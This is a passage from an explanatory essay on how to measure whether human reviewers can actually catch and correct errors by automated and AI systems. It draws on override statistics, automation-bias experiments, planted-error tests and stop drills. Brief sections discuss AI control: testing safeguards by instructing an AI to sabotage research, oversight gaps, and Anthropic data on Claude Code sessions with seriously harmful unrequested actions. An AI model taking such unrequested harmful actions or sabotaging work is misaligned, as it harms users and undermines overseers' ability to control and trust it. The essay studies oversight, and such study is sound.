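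In Spain, officers kept about 95% of VioGén scores both in 2014 and a decade later. Nothing may have changed, or changes in the system and in the officers' work may have cancelled out. For example, if the system had improved from 10% wrong scores to 5%, and officers had gone from catching half of the errors to catching all of them, they would have changed 5% of scores both times.

The judicial review of 98 killings can't provide the missing figure for h. Suppose officers had faced 1,000 dangerously low scores and had raised 900 of them. If police protection saved those 900 women, any killings would come from the 100 cases the officers missed. A judge who studied only the killings would see no successes, although the officers had caught 90% of the errors. To estimate h, a study would have to start from all the cases with a wrong score, including those in which nobody died.

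### A fault that tested the staff by accident

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers something close to such a set of cases. The county runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its staff decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 it introduced a tool that gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool also labelled a report a "mandatory screen-in" if the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, and staff then needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

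The county later discovered that the tool had calculated some scores from wrong data, often because database queries returned zero when a family's records did contain something. The county has since fixed the fault. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with what staff did. They studied 11,802 reports from before and after the county introduced the tool, leaving out those that the law required staff to investigate.

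Staff investigated 66% of the reports with a mandatory label and overrode the label on the other 34%. They overrode 43% of the wrong labels (h in the formula), so they must have overridden less than 34% of the correct ones (f). They did better than chance but still followed 57% of the wrong labels.

Staff did better when the tool underestimated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, but only about 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the families, and opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group but only 15% of the others. The visits thus gave some independent support to the staff's decisions. But when the displayed score was too high, staff noticeably corrected for it only in the highest range.

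These results don't show that staff noticed the wrong scores. A worker who heard an alarming call might have ordered an investigation without thinking about the score. Staff did not ignore the tool altogether, since before it arrived they investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for a mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. Staff could often reach a sound decision despite a bad score, which is valuable, but it is a different ability from recognising that the tool has broken down.

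It probably helped that staff could still look up the original records, which were often correct when the tool's data were not, and that they had learned to judge reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired later would do as well. The study can't isolate the effect of either advantage, because nobody assigned staff at random to work with or without it. It does show that experienced people can correct a system when their decisions affect real families, a condition that a laboratory experiment can't easily reproduce.

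The researchers also had an unusual opportunity to measure the staff's performance. They could do so only because the tool had failed and the county had kept the data needed to recalculate the scores and had been open about the fault.

### Review times and written reasons

Most offices can't wait for a useful fault to occur, but they can record more than overrides. Review time is the easiest measure to add. In December 2014 the average profiling interview in Poland took 5.2 minutes, which left about 20 seconds for each required question. The following year, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. These times are good evidence that many interviews were superficial, since a clerk can't explore a person's health, family and work history in four or five minutes.

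A long review is weaker evidence of a good one. The reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else, or read every page without knowing what to look for. An expert may also need only seconds to see that a routine case is in order. Comparing times across one reviewer's files is more informative. A reviewer who spends 40 seconds on simple files and six minutes on those with conflicting documents is probably reading them, while one who spends 40 seconds on every file probably isn't, whatever the average in her office.

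Written reasons let an auditor see what a reviewer noticed. The auditor can check "the system missed the applicant's second income" against the file, but not "on balance I disagree." Reasons would help expose the 90 false alarms in Office C. They would not distinguish Office A from Office B, because the 400 errors that Office B missed produced no overrides to explain.

Poland made this problem worse by requiring clerks to justify only their changes to the computer's profile. The software warned them that it registered every change, and the ministry could inspect the justifications. A clerk could avoid both the extra typing and the scrutiny by accepting the profile. An office that wants reasons without this pressure could ask for them in a random sample of cases, including those where the reviewer agreed with the system. It would also learn about the acceptances, which make up most of the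 record.

### What a target for overrides would do

Suppose a manager who worries that reviewers are too passive sets a minimum override rate of 3%, so that each of the three offices must now make 300 overrides in 10,000 cases. Office A has already caught all 100 of its errors, so it can meet the target only by overriding 200 correct outputs. Office B could meet it by finding 200 of the 400 errors it now misses, but that takes skill and time. It could also meet the target by overriding another 200 cases at random, which would include, on average, eight errors and 192 correct outputs. All three offices would then report an override rate of 3%, and two of them might be doing more harm than before.

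A maximum rate would cause the opposite problem. If the manager allowed no more than 50 overrides, the reviewers in Office A would have to leave 50 errors uncorrected. They might also stop looking for errors once they reached the limit.

Poland offers some evidence of how staff respond to targets, although the targets there were for results, not overrides. After the reform that introduced profiling, job centres with better performance figures received extra money they could pay out as bonuses. Staff responded by giving places on employment programmes to people who were already more likely to find work and needed the programmes least, since this was the easiest way to improve the figures.

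A target for the share of errors caught, together with a limit on false alarms, would be harder to meet with arbitrary overrides. But the office would first have to measure the share of errors caught and the false alarms, and it would then have little reason to care about the override rate.

### Capacity and oversight achieved

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes ways to track how much of their own research AI companies leave to AI systems, and whether people can still oversee it. It distinguishes "oversight capacity" from "oversight achieved", which explains much of the difficulty with these records. Oversight capacity is the ability to achieve oversight, including an understanding of the research and the resources to control it, such as staff and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is how much oversight people actually exercise. A company with the capacity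 for oversight may still forgo it to save money or through negligence.

This is close to Kenny's distinction between a power and its exercise, but exercising oversight includes more than overriding. An engineer who reads an AI system's code carefully, understands it and approves it has exercised oversight, even though the log records no override. Counting staff and tools as part of capacity brings back some of the risk of the vehicle fallacy, since a company can add both without catching more errors.

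Chan and colleagues propose separate measurements for capacity and for oversight achieved, rather than relying on resources alone. To measure capacity, a company could instruct an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled setting and count how often its safeguards catch the attempts. To measure oversight achieved, it could record how much time researchers spend on review. It could also track defects in AI-generated work, along with the kind of review each piece received and whether anyone found the defect during that review or only later.

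Suppose reviewers find 30 defects in a batch of code, and tests and customers later reveal another 70. The reviewers caught at most 30% of the defects, since some may still be hidden. If the same people catch 80% in a controlled exercise with ample time, they have a general ability that their normal working conditions keep them from using. A smaller workload would probably help them more than another training course.

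Anthropic has published a comparison of this kind for Claude Code. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm. The comparison covers only what manual approval achieved in those sessions, so it does not show what the same users could have caught if they had read every prompt.

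Chan and colleagues also define "oversight demand", the amount of oversight the work needs, and the "oversight gap", the difference between that demand and the oversight achieved. The gap can grow even if the reviewers work as well as ever. Suppose a team can properly check 500 pieces of code a week and rejects 2% of them, or ten. If its AI agents go from producing 500 pieces a week to 2,000, and the team approves the other 1,500 unread, it will still reject ten. Its override rate will fall from 2% to 0.5%, and a manager who watches only that rate may conclude that the agents have improved.

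## Experiments in which the AI's advice is wrong

An override record can't show how many errors reviewers missed unless somebody knows which outputs were wrong. Experimenters therefore use cases with known answers. They give participants AI advice that is right for some cases and wrong for others, and count how often the participants still reach the right answer.

Experimenters also need a baseline. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without an AI system's help, at least four weeks apart. This design can test whether wrong advice makes people perform worse than they would alone. Other experimenters compare people who receive wrong advice with people who receive correct advice. The gap is then usually larger because it also includes the benefit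 of correct advice.

Both designs test only part of override capacity. The experimenter gives participants the authority to disagree and chooses how much time and what information they get. No manager or faulty transfer can undo their answers. The experiment can show whether participants notice the error and have the skill to correct it, but not whether they would dare to do so at work.

### Overseeing a coding agent

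Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code failed an automatic test, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, its code passed the test but broke one of the requirements. The instructions explained that passing the test did not guarantee correct code.

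One of these silent defects was in a program that kept a running total of a member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three possible meanings of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked the work, behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check it, and effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect. Participants who missed a defect usually thought they had succeeded, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks.

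Most of them had also checked something:

| What participants did | Tasks (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the automatic test | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without such a targeted check. The biggest drop was from tasks with any extra check to tasks with a relevant one. A rule that reviewers must always check the agent's work would have changed little, since participants already did so in 92% of these tasks.

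Visible activity was also a poor guide to whether participants succeeded. In tasks where they fixed the defect, they spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during that time. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure. Participants took almost twice as long when they recognised a defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but they may have spent some of that time repairing it.

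The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. Participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

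### Knee scans and the 45.5% figure

In a randomised crossover study from 2023, 40 clinicians each read 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without, two weeks apart. Bauer cites the finding that 45.5% of the mistakes made with AI help were due to automation bias, and treats it as a failure of the oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act requires. That figure may overstate the harm done by a wrong AI diagnosis.

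With the AI system's help, clinicians made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings, and 132 of those mistakes (45.5%) were due to automation bias. Without the system, the same clinicians made about 1,020 mistakes. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with its help. The share of mistakes due to automation bias was high partly because the system had helped them avoid so many others.

The study's breakdown of the readings makes it possible to separate the scans that the system got right from those it got wrong:

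| | AI diagnosis right | AI diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of readings | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| Clinicians correct without AI | 88% | 77% |
| Clinicians correct with AI | 99% | 67% |

When the AI diagnosis was wrong, seeing it lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 10 percentage points. Comparing their accuracy with wrong and right advice would have given a larger gap, 32 points, because right advice helped and the system tended to be wrong about harder scans.

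The clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in two-thirds of the readings where the system was wrong, so they had a substantial ability to correct it. But when they saw a wrong AI diagnosis, they got wrong about a quarter of the readings they had got right on their own. The researchers counted all 132 of these as automation bias. Some were probably ordinary inconsistency, since in about 64 other readings the clinicians were wrong on their own but correct after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis.

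The least experienced group gained most from the system, with accuracy rising from 79.0% to 95.5%. The system also misled them most often, 4.5 times each on average, compared with 1.6 for the experts. Clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that it had misled them at all. Their answers, like the programmers' confidence ratings, are a reason not to measure oversight by asking overseers how well they do it.

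### Doctors who consult a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors could see the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six.

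Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the scoring guide was designed to detect uncritical acceptance of wrong information. Doctors with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT.

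If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the unadjusted gap on the other three was about 23 points. But both groups received recommendations, so the trial can't show whether the flawed ones made doctors perform worse than they would have alone.

People can also make too little use of good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but doctors with access to it had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources. The adjusted difference between the two groups of doctors was two points, and the plausible range ran from four points worse with GPT-4 to eight points better.

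The researchers did not measure why the doctors did not benefit more. The doctors may have rejected correct suggestions, in which case they needed to override the AI less often, or they may have asked questions that did not produce correct suggestions, in which case better questions would help. An employer who teaches reviewers only to be suspicious may therefore cause more false alarms without helping the reviewers recognise errors.

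### The mammography experiment and later work

The best-known experiment on wrong AI advice is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

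Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. These falls are much larger than those in the knee study, but they are measured against accuracy with correct suggestions rather than accuracy without aid. The radiologists also had to rate the mammograms on a scale, so an error did not necessarily mean missing a cancer.

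Later researchers found similar effects elsewhere, though not always of similar size. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound staff, cites work in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after being warned that the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved results overall but led people to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. The review found no comparable experiment in live ultrasound scanning.

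An AI system can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 breast scans with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI system failed to mark, the median share that readers found was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included unusually many AI errors, but it suggests that reviewers can treat the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong.

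In another experiment that Sánchez reports, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice but attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice harmed accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice when uncertain. If so, a second reviewer who sees the first reviewer's verdict before examining the file could be misled much as if the verdict had come from a machine.

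### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed about 7% of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred contained one, they missed about 30%. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner, and may want stronger evidence before they say they have found something.

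An overseer of a reliable AI system may face an extreme version of this task. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes German radiologists who interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. Suppose six in every 1,000 women have a detectable cancer and an AI system misses a tenth of these cancers. A radiologist who reads 300 women's scans a week would then see a cancer the system missed about once every five and a half weeks.

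Wrong advice is far more common in the experiments than at work. It made up 30% of the mammography suggestions after the first ten, and half of the recommendations given to the flawed-advice group in the Pakistani trial. The rare-target effect seems likely to apply to AI errors too. If it does, reviewers would catch a smaller share of errors at work than in these experiments.

Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint that people relax quickly after a visible failure. When a silent defect came straight after the failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only one of 11. The second figure comes from six people, and comparing the groups was not the main purpose of the experiment, so the drop may be much smaller in general.

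Reviewers who catch a smaller share of errors can still let fewer through if the AI system makes fewer errors. If a system makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 outputs and reviewers catch 80%, 200 get through. If an improved system makes 100 errors and reviewers catch only 50%, 50 get through. The people affected are better off, although the reviewers' capacity to override has fallen. That weaker capacity becomes dangerous if the remaining errors are especially serious, or if everyone assumes that the reviewers will catch them.

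### Remedies that researchers have tested

Warnings and training have not been enough to stop wrong AI advice from misleading clinicians. Before the knee study began, the researchers showed clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and told them not to rely completely on the system, especially when its confidence was low. The screen showed that confidence as a percentage and a colour, yet wrong diagnoses misled clinicians most often in a range where the displayed confidence was only 25%. In the Pakistani trial, flawed recommendations lowered doctors' scores even though every doctor had taken the 20-hour course. Because they had all taken it, the trial can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

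The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy* lists safeguards that the mammography researchers suggested, including showing the system's confidence, teaching users how it reasons and making them feel accountable. The knee study shows that a confidence display can fail.

A more specific warning worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 doctors trained to use AI. They diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

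The improvement covers all six cases, so it may partly reflect greater trust in correct recommendations. The errors may also have been unusually easy for other models to recognise, because the researchers had planted them. When a language model makes a mistake on its own, other models trained on similar material may share the mistake and approve it.

An organisation can also hide advice that is likely to mislead. In the knee study, researchers estimated the effect of hiding the AI diagnosis from clinicians for the 16 of 200 scans in a range where the system was more likely to mislead than to help. Misled readings would have fallen by 41.7%, from 132 to 77, while readings that the system corrected would have fallen by only 3.2%. Total mistakes would have fallen by 8.6%, from 290 to 265.

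These figures come from a simulation that replaced the clinicians' aided answers with their earlier or later unaided ones. The researchers also used the same readings to choose the range and to estimate the benefit, which tends to overstate how well a remedy will work on new cases. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaboration*, also explore withholding predictions that may be unreliable for some groups of patients. Hiding advice depends on knowing where the system is weak, so it offers little protection against a new kind of error.

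Another remedy is to make people judge a case before they see the AI system's answer. Dissanayake and colleagues mention this kind of "cognitive forcing" but did not test it. In a 2021 online experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three forms of cognitive forcing, one of which asked for the participant's own decision first. Taken together, the three forms reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the advice did. Participants rated the most effective forms lowest, which makes busy staff less likely to keep using them.

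Judging first also takes time, and using an AI system saves less if a person has to examine every case from the beginning. But it gives an auditor a useful record of the reviewer's own view from before the AI could influence it.

Feedback may help too. Participants in the coding experiment saw how their first three programs had performed before starting the next three. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They did not check more often in the second round, but they recognised defects more often. All participants received feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain. One participant said that unexpectedly failing a task had suggested "there might be a trap". That suspicion could fade in a job where traps are rare.

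### From the laboratory to the workplace

Participants in an experiment have less reason to be careful than staff whose mistakes can hurt someone, so the laboratory results may underestimate what motivated staff can do. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, one of the programmers said the tasks felt low-stakes and they would have checked more if the work had been serious. But people also accept wrong advice when the stakes are real. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs.

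Most experiments also test one person at a time, whereas many workplaces have a second check. In NHS breast screening, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, two people read each mammogram, and a further review settles disagreements. If each reader alone would find 39% of the cancers that an AI system had missed, two readers working independently would together find about 63%. If both had seen the same AI output, they would tend to overlook the same cancers, and the second reader would add less.

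Large studies of real screening are more encouraging than the laboratory work. Sánchez reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives detection rates for the German programme of 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, with a similar share of women called back for further tests.

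These results measure how well people and machines perform together. They could occur even if radiologists catch very few of the system's errors, provided that the system finds enough cancers the radiologists would have missed. A hospital deciding whether to adopt such a system needs the combined result. If it plans to rely on its radiologists when the system fails, it also needs to know how well they do when the system is wrong.

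Workload and superiors are harder to reproduce. Someone who checks six programs in a quiet room does not have a queue of patients outside, and a volunteer who rejects an AI suggestion does not have to explain it to the manager who bought the system. Experimenters could add some of this pressure by, for example, giving every participant the same cases but telling half of them that a supervisor will question each disagreement with the AI system. If that half caught fewer errors, the difference would show how much fear of a superior can suppress the ability to catch errors.

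## Planted errors and drills in working systems

An organisation can include the queue and the manager in a test by creating the occasion for an override during ordinary work.

Suppose a bank wants to know whether its loan officers could correct or stop the AI system that decides loan applications. It has three things to find out:

- Would an officer notice a wrong decision? The bank can plant an error, which means putting a known wrong output into her work and seeing whether she catches it.
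- Would her correction survive? In a contested override, someone questions a correct override or sets a tight deadline. The tester records whether the officer persists and whether the bank lets her decision stand.
- Could the bank manage without the system? In a stop drill, the bank halts the system and processes applications by hand.

An officer who is good at spotting errors may back down as soon as her manager doubts her. Even if a bank's officers catch every error and defend every correction, the bank may still have too few people to process applications without the system.

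### Planting errors without harming anyone

The bank could plant errors in five steps:

1. Name the kind of error, such as a misread salary, and decide how soon an officer should catch it.
2. Collect old applications on which two experts have independently agreed. In some, replace the system's correct decision with the wrong one that a misread salary would have produced. Leave the others alone.
3. Give the applicants invented names and mix the applications into the ordinary queue. Only someone outside the team should know which they are.
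4. Block every letter, payment and credit check that a test application would otherwise trigger.
5. Record which wrong decisions the officers override, which correct ones they override and how long they take. Afterwards, tell the officers what happened, and delete the test applications from the bank's statistics and from any data used to retrain the system.

The test can affect real people even though its loan applicants are invented. If the officers spend eight minutes on each of 60 planted errors and 60 correct applications, the test takes 16 hours of their time while real applicants wait. Some offices, such as those handling child welfare, need stronger safeguards. A worker who believes an invented report might send a colleague to a stranger's home, so every address and telephone number in it should lead back to the tester.

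If an invented case would look fake, the tester can instead change the AI system's output on a copy of a real case, provided that someone has already decided the real case properly and nothing done to the copy can affect the person concerned.

### Threat images in airport baggage scans

Many airports plant errors in live work every day. Their X-ray machines occasionally add a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* gives three reasons for it: security officers (screeners) see threats more often, they get feedback that real threats are too rare to provide, and the airport can measure how well they do.

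A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether it had planted one. If it had, she examines the bag again without the added picture, in case there is also a real threat. If it hadn't, staff search the bag. Hofer and Schwaninger explain that a message also appears if she misses a planted threat. The test doesn't endanger the passenger because the planted weapon is only an image on the screen.

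*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of results from one European airport. Its machines had planted threats in 2.9% of the images, and 728 screeners had responded to about 1.2 million of them. The airport had also run covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This allowed the researchers to check whether detecting planted images was closely related to detecting real items.

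Screeners found the test item in 79% of nearly 1,200 covert tests. Those who caught more planted threats also did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher on planted threats went with almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would mean a pass rate of about 85% instead of 79%. An earlier study by other researchers had found this link in one data set but not in another, so this much larger study is useful support for the method.

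Screeners caught a larger share of the planted threats than of the real items. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who catches 90% of planted threats should not be expected to catch 90% of real ones. The scores are therefore better for comparing screeners, or tracking them over time, than for estimating how many weapons would get through.

### Contesting an override

To test whether a correction survives, the tester starts with a case in which the AI system is wrong and the loan officer has overridden it. The officer's supervisor then sends her a prepared message saying the system is usually right about such applicants and asking her to confirm her decision within ten minutes. The tester notes whether she changes her mind. If she doesn't, the tester follows the decision through the bank's software to a dummy account to check that nothing reverses it.

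A drill in which the supervisor follows a script tests the officer but not the supervisor. The tester can find out whether he would let her decision stand only by sending him an override without telling him that the case is invented. The tester should also challenge some mistaken overrides. If every challenge were wrong, an officer who never backs down would do well, even though a good officer changes her mind when the file shows she should.

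Suppose the officers notice and override 30 of 60 planted errors. They stand by 20 of these overrides when a supervisor questions them, and 15 of those reach the final record. The bank has then corrected 25% of the planted errors, although a test that measured only noticing would have given 50%.

If the case is invented, no applicant is at risk, but the officer is still under real pressure. The bank should tell staff in advance that it sometimes runs such tests, explain each one soon afterwards and keep the results out of their appraisals. Otherwise, officers may reasonably conclude that it is safest to agree with any supervisor who expresses doubt.

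Similarly, *Human review*, part of the audit toolkit from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), proposes "mystery shopping" exercises that supply deliberately misleading information "if the human disagrees with the AI". The wording is loose and could mean giving reviewers a misleading output to see whether they disagree with it, which would be a planted error. But the literal meaning is that reviewers receive the misleading information after they disagree, which makes the exercise a contested override. For example, a loan officer might reverse a refusal and then receive a false note that the system has found more debts.

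That test would be fair only if the officer could discover from the file that the note was false. Otherwise she might sensibly accept it, and the tester would mistake her good judgement for weakness. The toolkit's claim that the exercise "ensures" meaningful human input is also too strong, because a test can only show whether the input was meaningful in the cases tested. The toolkit lists mystery shopping as an option to consider rather than a main expectation, and gives no results.

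The ICO also wants organisations to be able to review or overturn a reviewer's decision, in case one reviewer goes "rogue". This second review is a sensible protection against bad overrides, but it could also overturn a good one. A contested override should therefore go through the second review as well.

### Stopping the system and working by hand

Before a stop drill, the bank decides how much disruption its customers could bear, for example a wait of no more than two days. It limits the drill to a small share of its applications, such as those from one region. Someone then orders the system to stop, using the channel that staff would use in an emergency. Observers time how long the system takes to halt and check that no queued decisions go out afterward. The region's usual staff process new applications by hand. When the drill ends, the bank checks that every applicant has received exactly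 one answer.

To protect customers, staff can handle urgent applications first, and the bank can decide beforehand how large a backlog would end the drill. A copy of the system can keep running, with its decisions saved but not sent, so that the bank can return to it quickly. But managers should not bring in extra people for the day.

The length of the drill matters too. Suppose the region receives 120 applications a day and its staff can process 80 by hand. After one day, 40 applications are waiting, which is half a day's work. After four days, 160 are waiting, and a new applicant would wait two days. A one-day drill would look like a success even though the region would reach its limit by the end of the fourth day.

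British regulators already require financial firms to prepare for the loss of their systems. Firms must identify their important services, set a limit on the disruption to each, and show that they can stay within it in severe but plausible conditions. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that firms should apply these rules to their AI systems and rehearse working without them. Shelby does not count a documented fallback as a control if it has no staff or money. Human oversight is likewise not a control if the people who would take over can no longer do the work unaided.

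Two of Shelby's invented examples show why a firm should find out early whether it could work without its AI system. A firm whose AI assistant answers customers' questions can return to its call centre if it hasn't cut too many of the centre's staff. Another firm has replaced its older rules-based program for monitoring payments with an AI model and scrapped the program, so it can practise giving the order to stop but has no earlier system to return to.

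A drill that begins with an order also doesn't test whether staff know when to give one. Shelby points out that a failing AI system may keep producing answers on time and in the right format while more and more of them are wrong. A firm that monitors only whether the system is running will see no problem. Shelby recommends testing the system regularly on cases with known answers and deciding in advance how many errors would count as a failure. A more demanding drill could show staff a copy of the system's output that gradually gets worse and record when someone orders a stop.

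Shelby describes a method but reports no results from such drills. Existing rules give British financial firms a reason to hold these drills, but do not show how well human staff would replace an AI system.

### What 60 planted errors can show

The three offices with an override rate of 1% looked identical in their records. Office A caught every error, Office B caught a fifth of them, and Office C did no better than chance. If each office now receives 60 planted errors, the results might look like this:

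| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 60 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Share caught | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| True share that would fit this result | At least about 95% | About 12% to 32% | At most about 5% |

The last row uses the usual 95% confidence level. It shows that a fairly small test can distinguish three offices that couldn't be told apart from 10,000 ordinary decisions each. The test is less good at showing that a miss rate is very low. Reviewers who miss 5% of errors would still catch all 60 planted errors about once in every 22 tests, so Office A can't claim a miss rate much below 5%. To claim 1%, it would have to plant about 300 errors and catch them all.

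These ranges hold only if the 60 results are independent and the planted errors are typical of those the office wants to catch. If one careless reviewer receives 20 of the planted errors, or if all 60 repeat the same mistake, the real uncertainty is larger.

A result for a whole office is also a poor measure of any one person in it. If ten reviewers share 60 planted errors, each sees only six. At the European airport, Buser and colleagues worked out how many planted threats it took to distinguish screeners by performance. They split each screener's results in half and checked how closely the two scores agreed. They used this to estimate reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than luck.

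Reaching a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups, took 93 planted threats per screener in the first six months. It took 189 in the last six months, because most screeners were by then scoring so highly that their scores differed less. When a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, the researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 planted threats per screener. An office that plants 60 errors a year can therefore judge its overall performance, but it would be unfair to discipline a reviewer for missing four out of six.

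### Why testers must score correct cases too

A reviewer who overrides everything will catch all 60 planted errors, so the tester also has to count how often she overrides correct outputs. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes the four possible results in terms of signal detection theory. A screener can find a threat (a hit), miss it, raise a false alarm over a harmless bag or correctly let the bag through.

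Signal detection theory combines the hit rate and the false alarm rate into one measure of sensitivity, called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who overrides 84% of wrong outputs and 16% of correct ones has a d′ of about 2. A reviewer who can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones has a d′ of 0, whether they override half of each, everything or nothing.

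Sensitivity also helps separate skill from readiness to override. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors with a false alarm rate of 5% has a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.64. If she becomes more suspicious but no more skilled, her d′ stays the same, but her false alarm rate might rise to 20% and her hit rate to about 79%. A manager who looked only at the hit rate would think her judgement had improved.

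In Office C, reviewers override 1% of wrong outputs and 1% of correct ones, so d′ is 0. Office B is harder to score because it has no false alarms, and z(0%) is minus infinity. Statisticians often correct for this by adding half a case to each count and one to each total. With this correction, Office B's d′ would be about 1.6 if it had no false alarms in 60 correct cases, and about 3.1 if it had none in 9,500. Testers therefore need many correct cases to measure a low false alarm rate, but these are usually easy to find because most of an office's ordinary work is correct.

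A high d′ would suggest that Office B's reviewers can recognise errors but are reluctant to override them. But they might instead read one file in five carefully and approve the rest unread, which would also produce a hit rate of 20% and no false alarms. The usual formula assumes that reviewers examine every case in much the same way. Before encouraging them to override more often, the office should find out how long they spend on each file.

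Airports have difficulty scoring screeners on images without a planted threat. The system in the study by Buser and colleagues recorded only the total number of these images that were rejected. Many of those rejections were justified, for instance because a passenger had packed too much liquid. The researchers therefore had no usable false alarm rate and could not calculate d′. Some high-scoring screeners may simply have been more willing to reject images.

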